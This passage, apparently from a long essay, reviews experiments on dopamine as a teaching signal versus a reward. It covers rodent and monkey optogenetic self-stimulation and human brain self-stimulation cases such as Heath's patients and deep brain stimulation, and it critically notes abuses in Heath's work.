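| Suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the sugar | The mice learn nothing, and the first cue causes a dip | All the mice learned, and the first cue caused a rise |

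The first result is especially hard to explain with the standard model. The first drops should have produced the largest responses, because a reward is most surprising when the animal has no reason to expect it. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which makes it unlikely that they only gradually learned that sugar was good.

But the standard model's predictions depend on how it represents time and the animal's situation. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a different representation might fit their data, but argue that the freedom to choose one makes the standard model impossible to refute. Their own proposal still includes prediction errors about how often events occur.

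Uchida's group replied with *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then added extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the original cue. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither response changed. This is a problem for the causal model. In the tone example, only 25% of the food follows the tone, whether or not another cue comes before the other 30 pieces, so the model predicts a weaker response to the tone in both cases.

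Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the learner also assigns a value to the time between trials. Extra rewards that arrive without a cue make waiting more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement on waiting. If another cue comes before the extra rewards, that cue gains the value instead, and the value of waiting stays low. Qian and colleagues used the freedom that Namboodiri's group had complained about, but to explain a result that the causal model predicts incorrectly.

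The dispute continues over dopamine ramps, which are gradual rises in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A simple prediction-error model does not predict ramps unless one assumes that value climbs more and more steeply near the goal. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps in mice only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, propose another account, in which learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when a reward will come. Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit discovered in Uchida's laboratory does not completely rule out the causal model, because that model also compares the present with the recent past.

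### Learning that one thing follows another

A different objection accepts that dopamine signals errors but disputes what the animal learns from them. In model-free learning, a burst of dopamine makes the preceding cue more valuable without teaching the animal what the cue leads to. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, found that dopamine bursts taught animals what the cue leads to but didn't make the cue itself more valuable.

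The researchers first taught rats, without using any food, that a light came before a sound, X. They then played a new sound, C, along with the light. Since the light already predicted X, the rats should not have learned that C did too. But the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons for one second at the start of X. Later they taught the rats that X meant food.

When the rats next heard C, they went to look for food. They had apparently learned that C leads to X, and combined this with their later knowledge that X leads to food. The researchers also gave them a lever that played C. If the dopamine had made C valuable in itself, the rats should have pressed this lever more than one that played a comparison sound, but they did not. They did press a lever that played X, and one that stimulated the same dopamine neurons.

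The lack of pressing for C is weak evidence on its own, because the experiment had only eight rats in each group and each rat received only eight bursts with C. A second experiment, with 14 rats in each group and more bursts, tested the two explanations against each other. Rats that experience a pair of cues too many times become worse at combining them with later knowledge about food. If dopamine strengthens the link between two cues, extra bursts should bring on this decline sooner and make the rats look for food less, whereas added value should make them look for food more. The rats looked for food less, which supports the explanation that dopamine strengthens the link.

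*Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with cues that came after a reward. Rats normally learn about such cues, but they did not when the researchers inhibited their dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. The researchers describe dopamine as a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value.

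Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new theory that will either greatly improve the temporal-difference model or replace it. Dopamine neurons differ according to where their fibres go, and those running from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens and nearby regions match δ most closely. Some dopamine neurons respond when an animal gets a different food from the one it expected, even if the two are equal in value, so they can't be signalling errors in value alone. Devaluing a food also reduces the dopamine response to it before the animal could have relearned the food's value by trial and error. The evidence still supports the broad idea that dopamine helps animals correct their expectations, but not the claim that every burst is the single number δ.

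### "Wanting" without "liking"

Berridge and Robinson have long argued that dopamine affects what an animal does now, as well as what it learns for later, by producing the pull they call "wanting". They put the word in quotation marks because this process need not be conscious and differs from a considered desire. They do the same with "liking", by which they mean the brain's pleasure reaction, whether or not it is consciously felt.

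Researchers measure "liking" in rats by their facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as before. They had apparently lost the motivation to get food but not the pleasure of tasting it. Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, but if dopamine were the source of that pleasure, destroying it would probably have reduced the lip-licking.

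Levodopa, a drug the brain converts into dopamine, provides some evidence from people. Andrew Evans and colleagues reported in 2006 on a small group of patients with Parkinson's disease who took levodopa compulsively, in much larger amounts than they needed. After a dose, these patients released more dopamine in the lower part of the striatum than other patients. The more they released, the more they said they wanted the drug, but they did not say they liked it more.

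*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) also cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine chose infusions of it over salt water, even at doses too low for them to feel any pleasure or arousal. This shows that people can work for a drug without conscious pleasure, though they may still have had the kind of unconscious pleasure reaction Berridge believes in. In another experiment, thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who had seen neutral faces, and offered more money for it, although their reported mood had not changed.

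Dopamine could both signal errors in an animal's predictions and motivate the animal. Schultz and colleagues suggested in 1997 that the same signal might adjust an animal's predictions and influence its next action. Steinberg and colleagues mention that dopamine released by a cue may make the cue itself attractive.

### What would an animal that wanted dopamine be after?

Schultz's trained monkeys got a dopamine burst from an unexpected light that predicted juice, but none from the juice itself. If these bursts carry the reward prediction error, δ, a monkey that wanted the bursts should care more about the light than about the juice. If dopamine instead produces "wanting", a person who pursued dopamine for its own sake would be seeking stronger cravings, which might bring no pleasure.

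The rats without dopamine suggest that a different system produces "liking", so someone who wanted pleasure would do better to stimulate that system. Neuroscientists have not yet located an animal's primary reward r, and it may not exist as a single signal. A rat that presses a lever for dopamine stimulation therefore gives no direct evidence that it wants pleasure or r. Likewise, a person who turned down a lifetime of artificial pleasure might still find it hard to stop pressing a button that released dopamine.

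## Does an animal treat the dopamine teaching signal as a goal?

Rats will press a lever that activates their dopamine neurons. But Sharpe and colleagues found that bursts in these neurons let rats learn what a cue leads to without making the cue itself worth working for. If a burst adds no value to the cue before it, it is unclear why a rat would work to trigger one.

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, tested whether rats represent dopamine stimulation as an outcome, as they do a sugar pellet. A rat might press a lever only because earlier bursts of stimulation strengthened pressing (claim 1), or because it expects the stimulation and is trying to get it (claim 2).

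### Controlling neurons with light

The experiment used optogenetics, a method for controlling chosen neurons with light. Millard and colleagues injected a harmless virus into the ventral tegmental area of rats. The virus carried the gene for a channelrhodopsin, a protein from algae that opens in blue light and lets charged atoms into the cell, making the neuron fire. The gene works only in cells that contain an enzyme called Cre, which these rats make in their dopamine neurons, so the light acts directly only on those neurons. An electrode, by contrast, excites whatever nerve fibres pass near its tip. The researchers delivered the light in laser flashes through a thin fibre in the brain and could choose how fast the flashes came.

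When a rat gets an unexpected reward, its dopamine neurons typically fire at 10 to 20 hertz (Hz, or times per second) for 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. Six rats received flashes at 20 Hz for one second, which is close to a natural prediction error but lasts longer. Another five received flashes at 50 Hz for one second, which is far above the natural rate but is used in many self-stimulation studies.

### What a sound brings to mind

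Suppose a rat learns that a click means grain and a hiss means sugar. In separate sessions, without the sounds, it learns that the left lever delivers grain and the right lever delivers sugar. The experimenter then plays the click while both levers are available but neither delivers anything. Rats usually press the left lever more. If the click only made the rat keener on rewards in general, the rat would press both levers more. The click and the left lever never occurred together before the test, so the rat must have connected them through the grain. Psychologists call this effect Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, because what the rat learned about a signal (Pavlovian learning) affects an action it learned separately (instrumental learning).

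Millard and colleagues replaced one of the foods with dopamine stimulation. For ten days, one sound accompanied sucrose pellets and another stimulation. The rats gradually became more active during both sounds, whichever rate of stimulation they received, but they went to the food port only for the sucrose sound. They then spent eight days learning to press one lever for sucrose and another for stimulation. At first every press delivered sucrose or stimulation, depending on the lever. Later each press had a one in five chance of doing so, and finally one in ten.

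The rats stimulated at 20 Hz pressed for stimulation when each press delivered a burst, but they did not keep pressing when each burst required more presses, though they kept working for sucrose. The rats stimulated at 50 Hz worked about as hard for stimulation as for sucrose.

In the final test, the levers delivered nothing. The sucrose sound made both groups press the sucrose lever more. The sound for 50 Hz stimulation made rats press the stimulation lever more, and had about as strong an effect as the sucrose sound. The sound for 20 Hz stimulation had no reliable effect on how much rats pressed either lever. It also had no reliable effect in new rats that trained with either 20 Hz stimulation or food, so competition between the two rewards cannot explain the result.

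The 50 Hz rats therefore had a memory of the stimulation that was specific enough to connect a sound with a particular lever. This supports one part of claim 2, that the animal represents the signal as an outcome. It doesn't show that the rats pressed because they wanted the stimulation at that moment. Showing that would take a devaluation test of the stimulation.

### Was 20 Hz a weak reward or no reward?

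Millard and colleagues conclude that a dopamine burst the size of a natural prediction error is not itself a reward, and that animals do not experience dopamine as a rewarding event during ordinary learning. On this view, a rat working for 50 Hz stimulation is pursuing an artificial sensation, and its behaviour is weak evidence of what prediction errors normally do.

But the rats that stopped pressing the lever still made a great many nose pokes when each poke brought a 20 Hz burst. Rodents in other laboratories have made thousands in a session. The stimulation may be a small reward, worth one poke but not ten presses. Or it may strengthen whatever the rat has just done, and fail to sustain pressing when most presses bring nothing. Both explanations predict that rats will quit when each burst requires more presses.

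The lack of transfer at 20 Hz is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the time of the test, these rats were pressing the stimulation lever much less than the sucrose lever, so the sound had only a weak habit to trigger. With six rats, the test could also have missed a moderate effect. It was also poorly suited to detecting whether cues gain general value, since even the sucrose sound didn't make rats press both levers more. This weakens Millard and colleagues' broader conclusion that dopamine bursts give cues no general value, which they drew because neither stimulation sound increased pressing on both levers.

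It is also uncertain how closely 20 Hz stimulation matches the effect of food on dopamine release. When the researchers measured release in the nucleus accumbens of three rats, a food pellet released more dopamine than the 20 Hz flashes and about as much at its peak as the 50 Hz flashes. The release also lasted longer with food than with either. Stimulation at 50 Hz may therefore release a natural amount of dopamine, even though the rate is unnatural for the neurons. The 20 Hz rats may have worked less hard for stimulation than for sucrose because stimulation released less dopamine. However, Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, expected the same 20 Hz pattern to release about as much dopamine as sucrose does, citing earlier measurements.

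Millard and colleagues also recorded from seven neurons during both kinds of stimulation. The neurons could not keep up with 50 flashes a second, so they fired a similar number of times during both, but they fired their first ten impulses sooner at 50 flashes a second. The researchers conclude that how fast the neurons fire, rather than how many times, makes the stimulation rewarding.

### Teaching without rewarding

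The 20 Hz stimulation could still produce learning. Millard and colleagues showed this in nine other rats using Kamin's blocking procedure, in which rats normally learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the food. The researchers first paired each of two lights with a different food, then added a new sound to each light. For one of the light-sound pairs, they gave a 20 Hz burst as the food arrived. When they later played the sounds alone, the rats spent more time at the food port during the sound from that pair than during the other.

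The researchers then let the rats eat the food this sound predicted, and gave some of them lithium chloride immediately afterwards to make them ill. Those rats later spent less time at the port when they heard the sound. Dopamine had apparently taught them which food to expect, not just to visit the port.

The same nine rats also pressed a lever for 50 Hz stimulation, and those that had learned most from the 20 Hz bursts tended to press most (correlation about 0.6). Millard and colleagues take this as evidence that the same neurons can both drive learning and act as a reward, depending on how fast they fire. The result would also fit a simpler view, that a strong teaching signal is a reward. The correlation could also arise if the light reached more dopamine neurons in some rats than in others, since those rats would probably both learn more and press more.

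These statistics are fragile. The p-values for the blocking effect (0.047) and the correlation (0.045) are just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but they come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for each. The blocking effect is better supported because Steinberg and colleagues had already found something similar in other rats.

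### Does stimulation act as r or as δ?

The rate at which a rat presses a lever can also help show whether the dopamine burst from each press acts as a prediction error or as a reward. Suppose the burst fixes the prediction error δ at 1, whatever the rat expected. With a learning rate α of 0.5, each press then raises the value of pressing by 0.5. The value reaches 5 after ten presses and 50 after a hundred, so the rat should press faster and faster until it reaches its physical limit. If the burst instead counts as a primary reward r of 1, the error shrinks as the rat comes to expect the reward. The value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and levels off at 1, so the rat should settle at a steady pace.

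*Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?* (2024) reports that rats working for optogenetic dopamine stimulation kept to stable rates below their maximum, although their pursuit of stimulation drifted upwards over days and weeks. After comparing the rats with simulated learners, the researchers concluded that the dopamine bursts acted more like rewards than like prediction errors. Stable rates would also make sense if each burst added 1 to the natural prediction error instead of replacing it. If V is the reward the rat expects, the total error would be 1 + (0 − V), or 1 − V, the same as for a reward of 1. The finding therefore counts against the idea that stimulation overrides the rat's expectations, but it doesn't show that the rat wants the stimulation.

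Mice also adjust their effort to keep receiving stimulation. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) gave mice a five-second burst of 50 Hz stimulation for pressing a lever. When each burst required three presses and then five, instead of one, the mice pressed more and received about as many bursts as before. They changed levers when the researchers switched which one delivered stimulation. They also pressed less when stimulation came automatically and pressing delayed it. An animal pursuing stimulation as an outcome would be expected to behave this way, but the mice experienced the results of each change as they went along, so they could also have adjusted by trial and error.

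In a further test, with only four mice, the stimulation lasted as long as a mouse held the lever down. The mice's presses became shorter with practice, although mice that enjoyed the stimulation, or wanted as much of it as possible, should have learned to hold on. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the stimulation did not produce an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong. They could not rule out a delayed pleasure, or one that came from the sudden drop in dopamine when the stimulation ended.

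Dopamine stimulation can reinforce an action without having the effects of a natural reward. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, mice chose between two ports, and their choice usually led to one of two further ports where they might get a reward. Well-trained mice used each result to infer which further port was currently better, and chose accordingly. The researchers gave them dopamine stimulation for a fifth of a second at 25 Hz. These mice would also poke their noses into a port to receive this stimulation. Stimulation immediately after a choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation when the trial's result appeared had no detectable effect on the next choice, though natural rewards at that moment had a strong effect. The stimulation did make the mice start the next trial sooner.

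If the mice had treated the stimulation as an outcome worth having, they should have favoured choices that led back to where they had received it. That they did not is good evidence that claim 1 can be true of a signal in a situation where claim 2 is not. However, the mice were stimulated on only a quarter of the trials. If the timing did not depend on their choices, even a mouse that wanted the stimulation would have had no reason to choose differently.

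### Making outside things attractive

Sights and sounds that accompany a burst of dopamine can greatly change how hard an animal works for it. Wolff and Saunders let untrained rats poke their noses into a port to get one second of 20 Hz laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Some rats also saw a light and heard a tone with each burst. Rats without these cues still poked more than control rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser. But rats with the cues poked far more, and the difference appeared within the first ten minutes. They also kept poking during the burst, when further pokes did nothing. A natural rate of dopamine firing can therefore reinforce an action by itself, but much of the rats' effort depended on having an external cue to associate with it.

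Monkeys also prefer objects that come with dopamine stimulation. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, they chose between two pictures by looking at one. Both pictures led to the same juice, but one also led to stimulation. The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose that picture more often, and suggests that dopamine bursts teach other brain areas how valuable things are. But the monkeys might instead have chosen the picture to get the stimulation. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both pictures led to the same juice.

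Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) provide a stronger case in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They stimulated the central amygdala, a region involved in both desire and fear, rather than dopamine neurons. Rats could choose between sugar and an infusion of cocaine. Whether stimulation came with the sugar or the cocaine, they mostly ignored the other reward, and by the fourth day they chose the one paired with stimulation 87% of the time. Control rats chose the two about equally often.

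Other rats received the stimulation whenever they came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then stayed away or tried to bury it in bedding. The stimulated rats kept returning to sniff and nibble it and took an average of eight shocks on the third day. They flinched at each shock, so they apparently still felt it. They climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied it.

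Two further tests make it unlikely that these rats were simply using the rod as a lever for brain stimulation. An almost identical rod that came with stimulation but gave no shocks did not attract them. When the rats could get the stimulation by touching an empty metal spout, only 7 of 29 worked for it consistently. Warlow and colleagues propose that the stimulation intensifies the attraction of things that already matter to the animal. The stimulation can also intensify fear. When the shocks were unavoidable, the same kind of stimulation made rats freeze for longer at the sound that predicted the shocks.

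The rats did not seem to want pain either. Some held a paw back from the rod for a moment before touching it. Warlow and colleagues therefore distinguish "wanting what hurts" from "wanting to be hurt".

A follow-up, *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025), traced the effect to amygdala neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor. Rats received about 14 shocks a day when these neurons were stimulated, compared with fewer than two for control rats. The number fell to about two on a day without the laser and rose to between 11 and 12 when the laser was used again. This time about 60% of the rats also worked for the stimulation alone, under a looser criterion than in 2020, but the other 40% were still strongly attracted to the rod. Rats that worked for the stimulation took somewhat more shocks. The difference was not statistically reliable, but the groups were too small to rule out a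 modest link.

The rats that refused to work for the laser are the most informative, because brain stimulation strongly directed what they pursued, yet they did not pursue the stimulation itself. The light did not act directly on dopamine neurons, so we cannot conclude from this result what a natural dopamine burst does. But in the 2020 study, the ventral tegmental area was much more active in stimulated rats than in controls, which suggests that the dopamine system was involved.

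### Raising one's own dopamine without a device

An animal that wanted dopamine would not need a lever if it could raise its dopamine at will. In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) found that mice can learn to do this in part of the cortex. In untrained mice, dopamine there rose briefly about once every 140 seconds with no obvious cause. The researchers then gave nine mice a drop of sugar water whenever the level passed a threshold, and raised the threshold after each success. No light or sound indicated when to try.

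By the second day of training, the mice had raised their background level of dopamine, and the brief rises in dopamine had become larger and more frequent. These rises now began about five seconds before the mice licked for sugar, whereas before training they came about 11 seconds after licking. Three other mice that received sugar at random times showed no such increase, so sugar alone did not cause it.

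The increase disappeared when the researchers stopped giving sugar, and it came back in three mice that trained again with sugar. The mice could apparently raise their dopamine, but they did so to get sugar, not for the dopamine itself. However, Foo and colleagues measured dopamine in an area that processes touch. Rises there may not have the rewarding effect of stimulating the neurons that supply dopamine to the nucleus accumbens.

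People can also learn to raise activity in the ventral tegmental area, a dopamine-producing part of the midbrain. In neurofeedback, a person in a brain scanner watches a display of activity in one part of their brain while trying out ways to change it. In *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues first asked untrained people to motivate themselves however they liked. Their efforts did not consistently activate the ventral tegmental area. After training with the display, they could activate it without the display. The scans detect changes in blood oxygen, so they don't directly show how much dopamine the neurons released.

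Other groups have had less success. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) combined two studies in which 59 people tried to raise midbrain activity by imagining rewards. Once the feedback display was gone, people who had trained with accurate feedback did no better on average than people who had seen inverted feedback. Individuals varied widely, and those who improved most during training also tended to do better afterwards. According to *Co-Boost*, the plan for a treatment trial, cocaine users can learn the skill while the display is on, but one training session did not enable them to do it without the display.

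None of these experiments shows mice or people raising dopamine activity for its own sake. The mice did it for sugar, and the people did it because researchers asked them to, often by thinking of something else they would like. Nature Asia (2026) describes a trial in which participants used positive expectations to activate the region, with the aim of strengthening their response to a vaccine. It is also unclear whether the training changes behaviour. Alison Adcock, who worked with MacInnes, said the team had not yet tested this (Duke Today, 2016). A more direct test of wanting would be to leave trained people alone, with no task or display, and see whether they kept activating their midbrain.

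## What have people done when they could stimulate their own reward circuits?

A few people have had an electrode in their brain and a button or dial to control the current. Unlike rats, they could say what the stimulation felt like and why they used it. Most of the early cases come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans who began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950.

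### Heath's patients

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two patients who could stimulate their own brains, and concluded that people will stimulate parts of their brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, a repost of a 1969 book by the brain researcher José Delgado, appears to describe the same two people. One was a man with narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep suddenly. Over 17 weeks, a counter recorded how often he pressed the button for each of several points in his brain. He most often chose a point in the septal region, where Olds and Milner's rats had also stimulated themselves most. He said this button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The other patient, who had epilepsy, also pressed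 the septal button most, and it often made him think about sex.

The man with narcolepsy may have pressed for reasons other than enjoying the current. The septal button greatly relieved his sleepiness, so he may have used it to stay awake. He may also have kept pressing because an orgasm always seemed close. A rat with either motive would produce the same press counts as a rat that enjoyed the current.

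Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who had epilepsy, depression and a history of drug abuse. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's account from 1972. B-19 had a device that could stimulate several regions of his brain, and he soon concentrated on the septal region. He stimulated it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested each time Heath took the device away. His rate in the three-hour session was 400 an hour, well below the thousands that some of Olds's rats reached.

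Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) adds euphoria and relaxation. Kent Berridge, in the BBC's *The science of addiction*, instead cites B-19 as someone who wanted the current without enjoying it. The published descriptions of pleasure are mostly in Heath's words, so they are weak evidence of what B-19 felt. B-19 never called the current wonderful, but that is also weak evidence that he felt no pleasure. Berridge's interpretation also fits his own theory that wanting and liking can occur separately.

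B-19's protests at losing the device are more informative. He probably expected something from it that he wanted, which supports claim 2, that a learner represents the signal as an outcome and works for it. The current also increased his interest in sex, so it did not simply replace the things he would otherwise have pursued.

### Abuse and missing controls

Heath's work was abusive. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, and paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him while Heath stimulated his septal region. Many of Heath's other patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and he left electrodes in some of them for years. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that complications such as infections and seizures were common at first, and that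 septal stimulation did little for the patients' schizophrenia.

In another experiment from 1963, Heath's group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrodes these controls operated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as a clear case of mind control. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* adds that Heath tested a supposed brainwashing drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades. Yet *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that for almost twenty years nearly everything written about the programme praised it.

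These abuses also make the results less trustworthy, because a man in custody has good reason to tell his doctor what the doctor hopes to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into his data. Heath claimed, for example, that B-19 remained heterosexual after the experiment, but a later review of his work cast doubt on this.

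The press counts are harder to dismiss than the reported feelings. A bored patient, or one eager to please, might press any button, but these patients preferred the septal one to the others. A dummy button that the patient believed was real would have been a better control.

### The woman with the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. She soon found that the current also caused erotic sensations. She kept the stimulator at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

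At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and numb, her verbal abilities declined, and she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive.

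Her tampering is strong evidence for claim 2. A habit could explain why she kept turning the dial, but not why she looked for new ways to make the current stronger. Her requests for help show she also wanted to stop, but her desire for stimulation was usually stronger. But she wanted a particular sensation, and nothing in the report suggests she wanted it as her reward signal (claim 4).

Writers disagree about whether she enjoyed it. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, says it felt so good that she ignored every other discomfort. chemicalmind's *The Erotic Button* says it could not have been pleasure and quotes a description of the feeling as "pleasant discomfort". Portenoy and colleagues themselves called the response pleasurable, so denying that she felt any pleasure goes too far. But the pleasure they describe seems small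 compared with what she gave up for it. Berridge told chemicalmind that nobody would volunteer for such an electrode based on her description.

The electrode was in a part of the thalamus that relays touch and other bodily sensations, outside the dopamine pathways. The current may therefore have imitated a sexual touch, which set off her reward signal in the usual way. If so, she was pursuing an artificial source of reward, and her case is weaker evidence about direct stimulation of the signal.

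Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, which is treatment with implanted electrodes. One case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Doctors publish cases because they are unusual. Mind Hacks mentions one other, from 2005, of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a "morphine like" feeling he got from switching his stimulator on and off. By 2011, more than 35,000 people had received electrodes for Parkinson's and other movement disorders. Compulsive use therefore looks rare, but surgeons place these patients' electrodes in areas that control movement, and a patient who cannot adjust the current has little chance to overuse it.

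### Asking the doctor for more

Some patients who couldn't control the current themselves have asked their doctors to increase it. Nautilus retells a case that the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published in 2012. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. After his stimulator needed a new battery, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

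| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy felt almost out of control, and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, partly to save the battery. The next day he felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man went home on 3 volts and after a while stopped coming to his check-ups.

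He had felt the effect of 4 volts only briefly, and a day later he argued for having more of it in the future. A learned habit could not produce that request. He was asking for a future state that he remembered and wanted, which is a clear example of claim 2. But he did not want as much stimulation as possible, since he found 5 volts unpleasant and asked to be only a little happier. A learner that maximised its reward signal would also turn down 5 volts if the signal peaked at 4, so he may still have been after the signal.

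*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) describes a similar request from a young Dutch woman, drawing on a newspaper interview with her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys. She too had electrodes for obsessive-compulsive disorder. One setting made her very happy but did not reduce her compulsions, and she asked Denys to keep it because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to treat her complaints rather than make her happy, and turned the stimulator off.

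The electrodes were meant to relieve the woman's compulsions. She wanted to keep the stimulation even though it had failed to do this, so her request is one of the better examples of someone wanting the feeling itself. Schermer argues that feeling good is not the same as having a better life, and that it is unlikely, though not impossible, that the woman was better off. Schermer also questions how freely someone can make such a request while under the influence of the stimulation.

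That second worry applies to both cases, because both patients made their requests during stimulation. If the current itself increases wanting, a patient may ask for more only while it is on. It would be more informative to turn the current off until its effects faded, and then ask the patients whether they wanted it back.

### Electrodes for depression

In 2005 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of deep brain stimulation for severe depression that had resisted every other treatment. They stimulated area 25, a small part of the cortex that becomes active when people think of something sad. During the operation, their first patient suddenly felt very calm, as though spring were coming, and the feeling vanished when they switched off the current. The lasting improvement in such patients came gradually and without euphoria. Mayberg told Frank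 that another patient, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did.

Mayberg thinks doctors should not stimulate the reward system, because patients will end up demanding more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the surgeon Volker Coenen, in Bonn, have done so, targeting the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that rats eagerly press a lever to stimulate. Schlaepfer told Frank that they had never seen hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, in these patients. The worst reaction to too strong a current was a tingling feeling, as if from too much coffee.

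This counts against the idea that current in this tract inevitably overwhelms a person. But Schlaepfer was talking about mood, and a patient could want more current without becoming hypomanic. His patients were also severely depressed, so the same current might affect a healthy person differently.

Schlaepfer's group had earlier stimulated the nucleus accumbens in depressed patients, who usually could not tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change, but said that he was in Cologne and planned to visit its cathedral, which he had never seen. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years. If the stimulation caused these wishes, it made the patients want things in the world, but they showed no sign of wanting the stimulation itself.

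### Parkinson's patients and their pills

The nearest thing to a base rate comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Patients take levodopa to raise their dopamine, or other drugs that act on dopamine receptors. They keep the pills at home, so they can take more than prescribed. Doctors call compulsive overuse dopamine dysregulation syndrome. People with it take more than they need to control their movement symptoms and keep increasing the dose, even when it causes severe involuntary movements. Some hoard the drug. *The Identification and Challenges of Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome* (Sulaiman and Leppla, 2025) describes a man with presumed Parkinson's and a history of opioid addiction who said he took up to 20 pills a day, about 5 grams of levodopa. In hospital, he insisted that a more ordinary dose was not controlling his symptoms.

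Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, give estimates that 2.2% to 10.4% of patients develop the syndrome. *Impact of Impulse Control Disorders on Sleep-Wake Regulation in Parkinson's Disease* gives a lower range, 0.6% to 4%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease*, cite a British study that found it in 15 of 364 patients and an Italian one that found it in 7 of 202, a combined rate of just under 4%.

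The true rate could be lower, because the figures available to Zhang and colleagues all came from specialist clinics, which probably see more than their share of difficult cases. It could also be higher, because patients are often too embarrassed to admit overuse. Even at 10%, most people who have a dopamine-raising drug at home do not take it compulsively. Those who do tend to have developed Parkinson's young, to seek novelty and to drink more alcohol.

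Pills are a poor substitute for a button, however, because they raise dopamine slowly and across much of the brain, whereas rats work hardest for sudden, intense bursts. The syndrome is typically associated with fast-acting drugs, which fits the idea that dopamine is more rewarding when it rises quickly. But fast-acting drugs also wear off sooner, which may be another reason people take the next dose.

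### Pleasure or relief?

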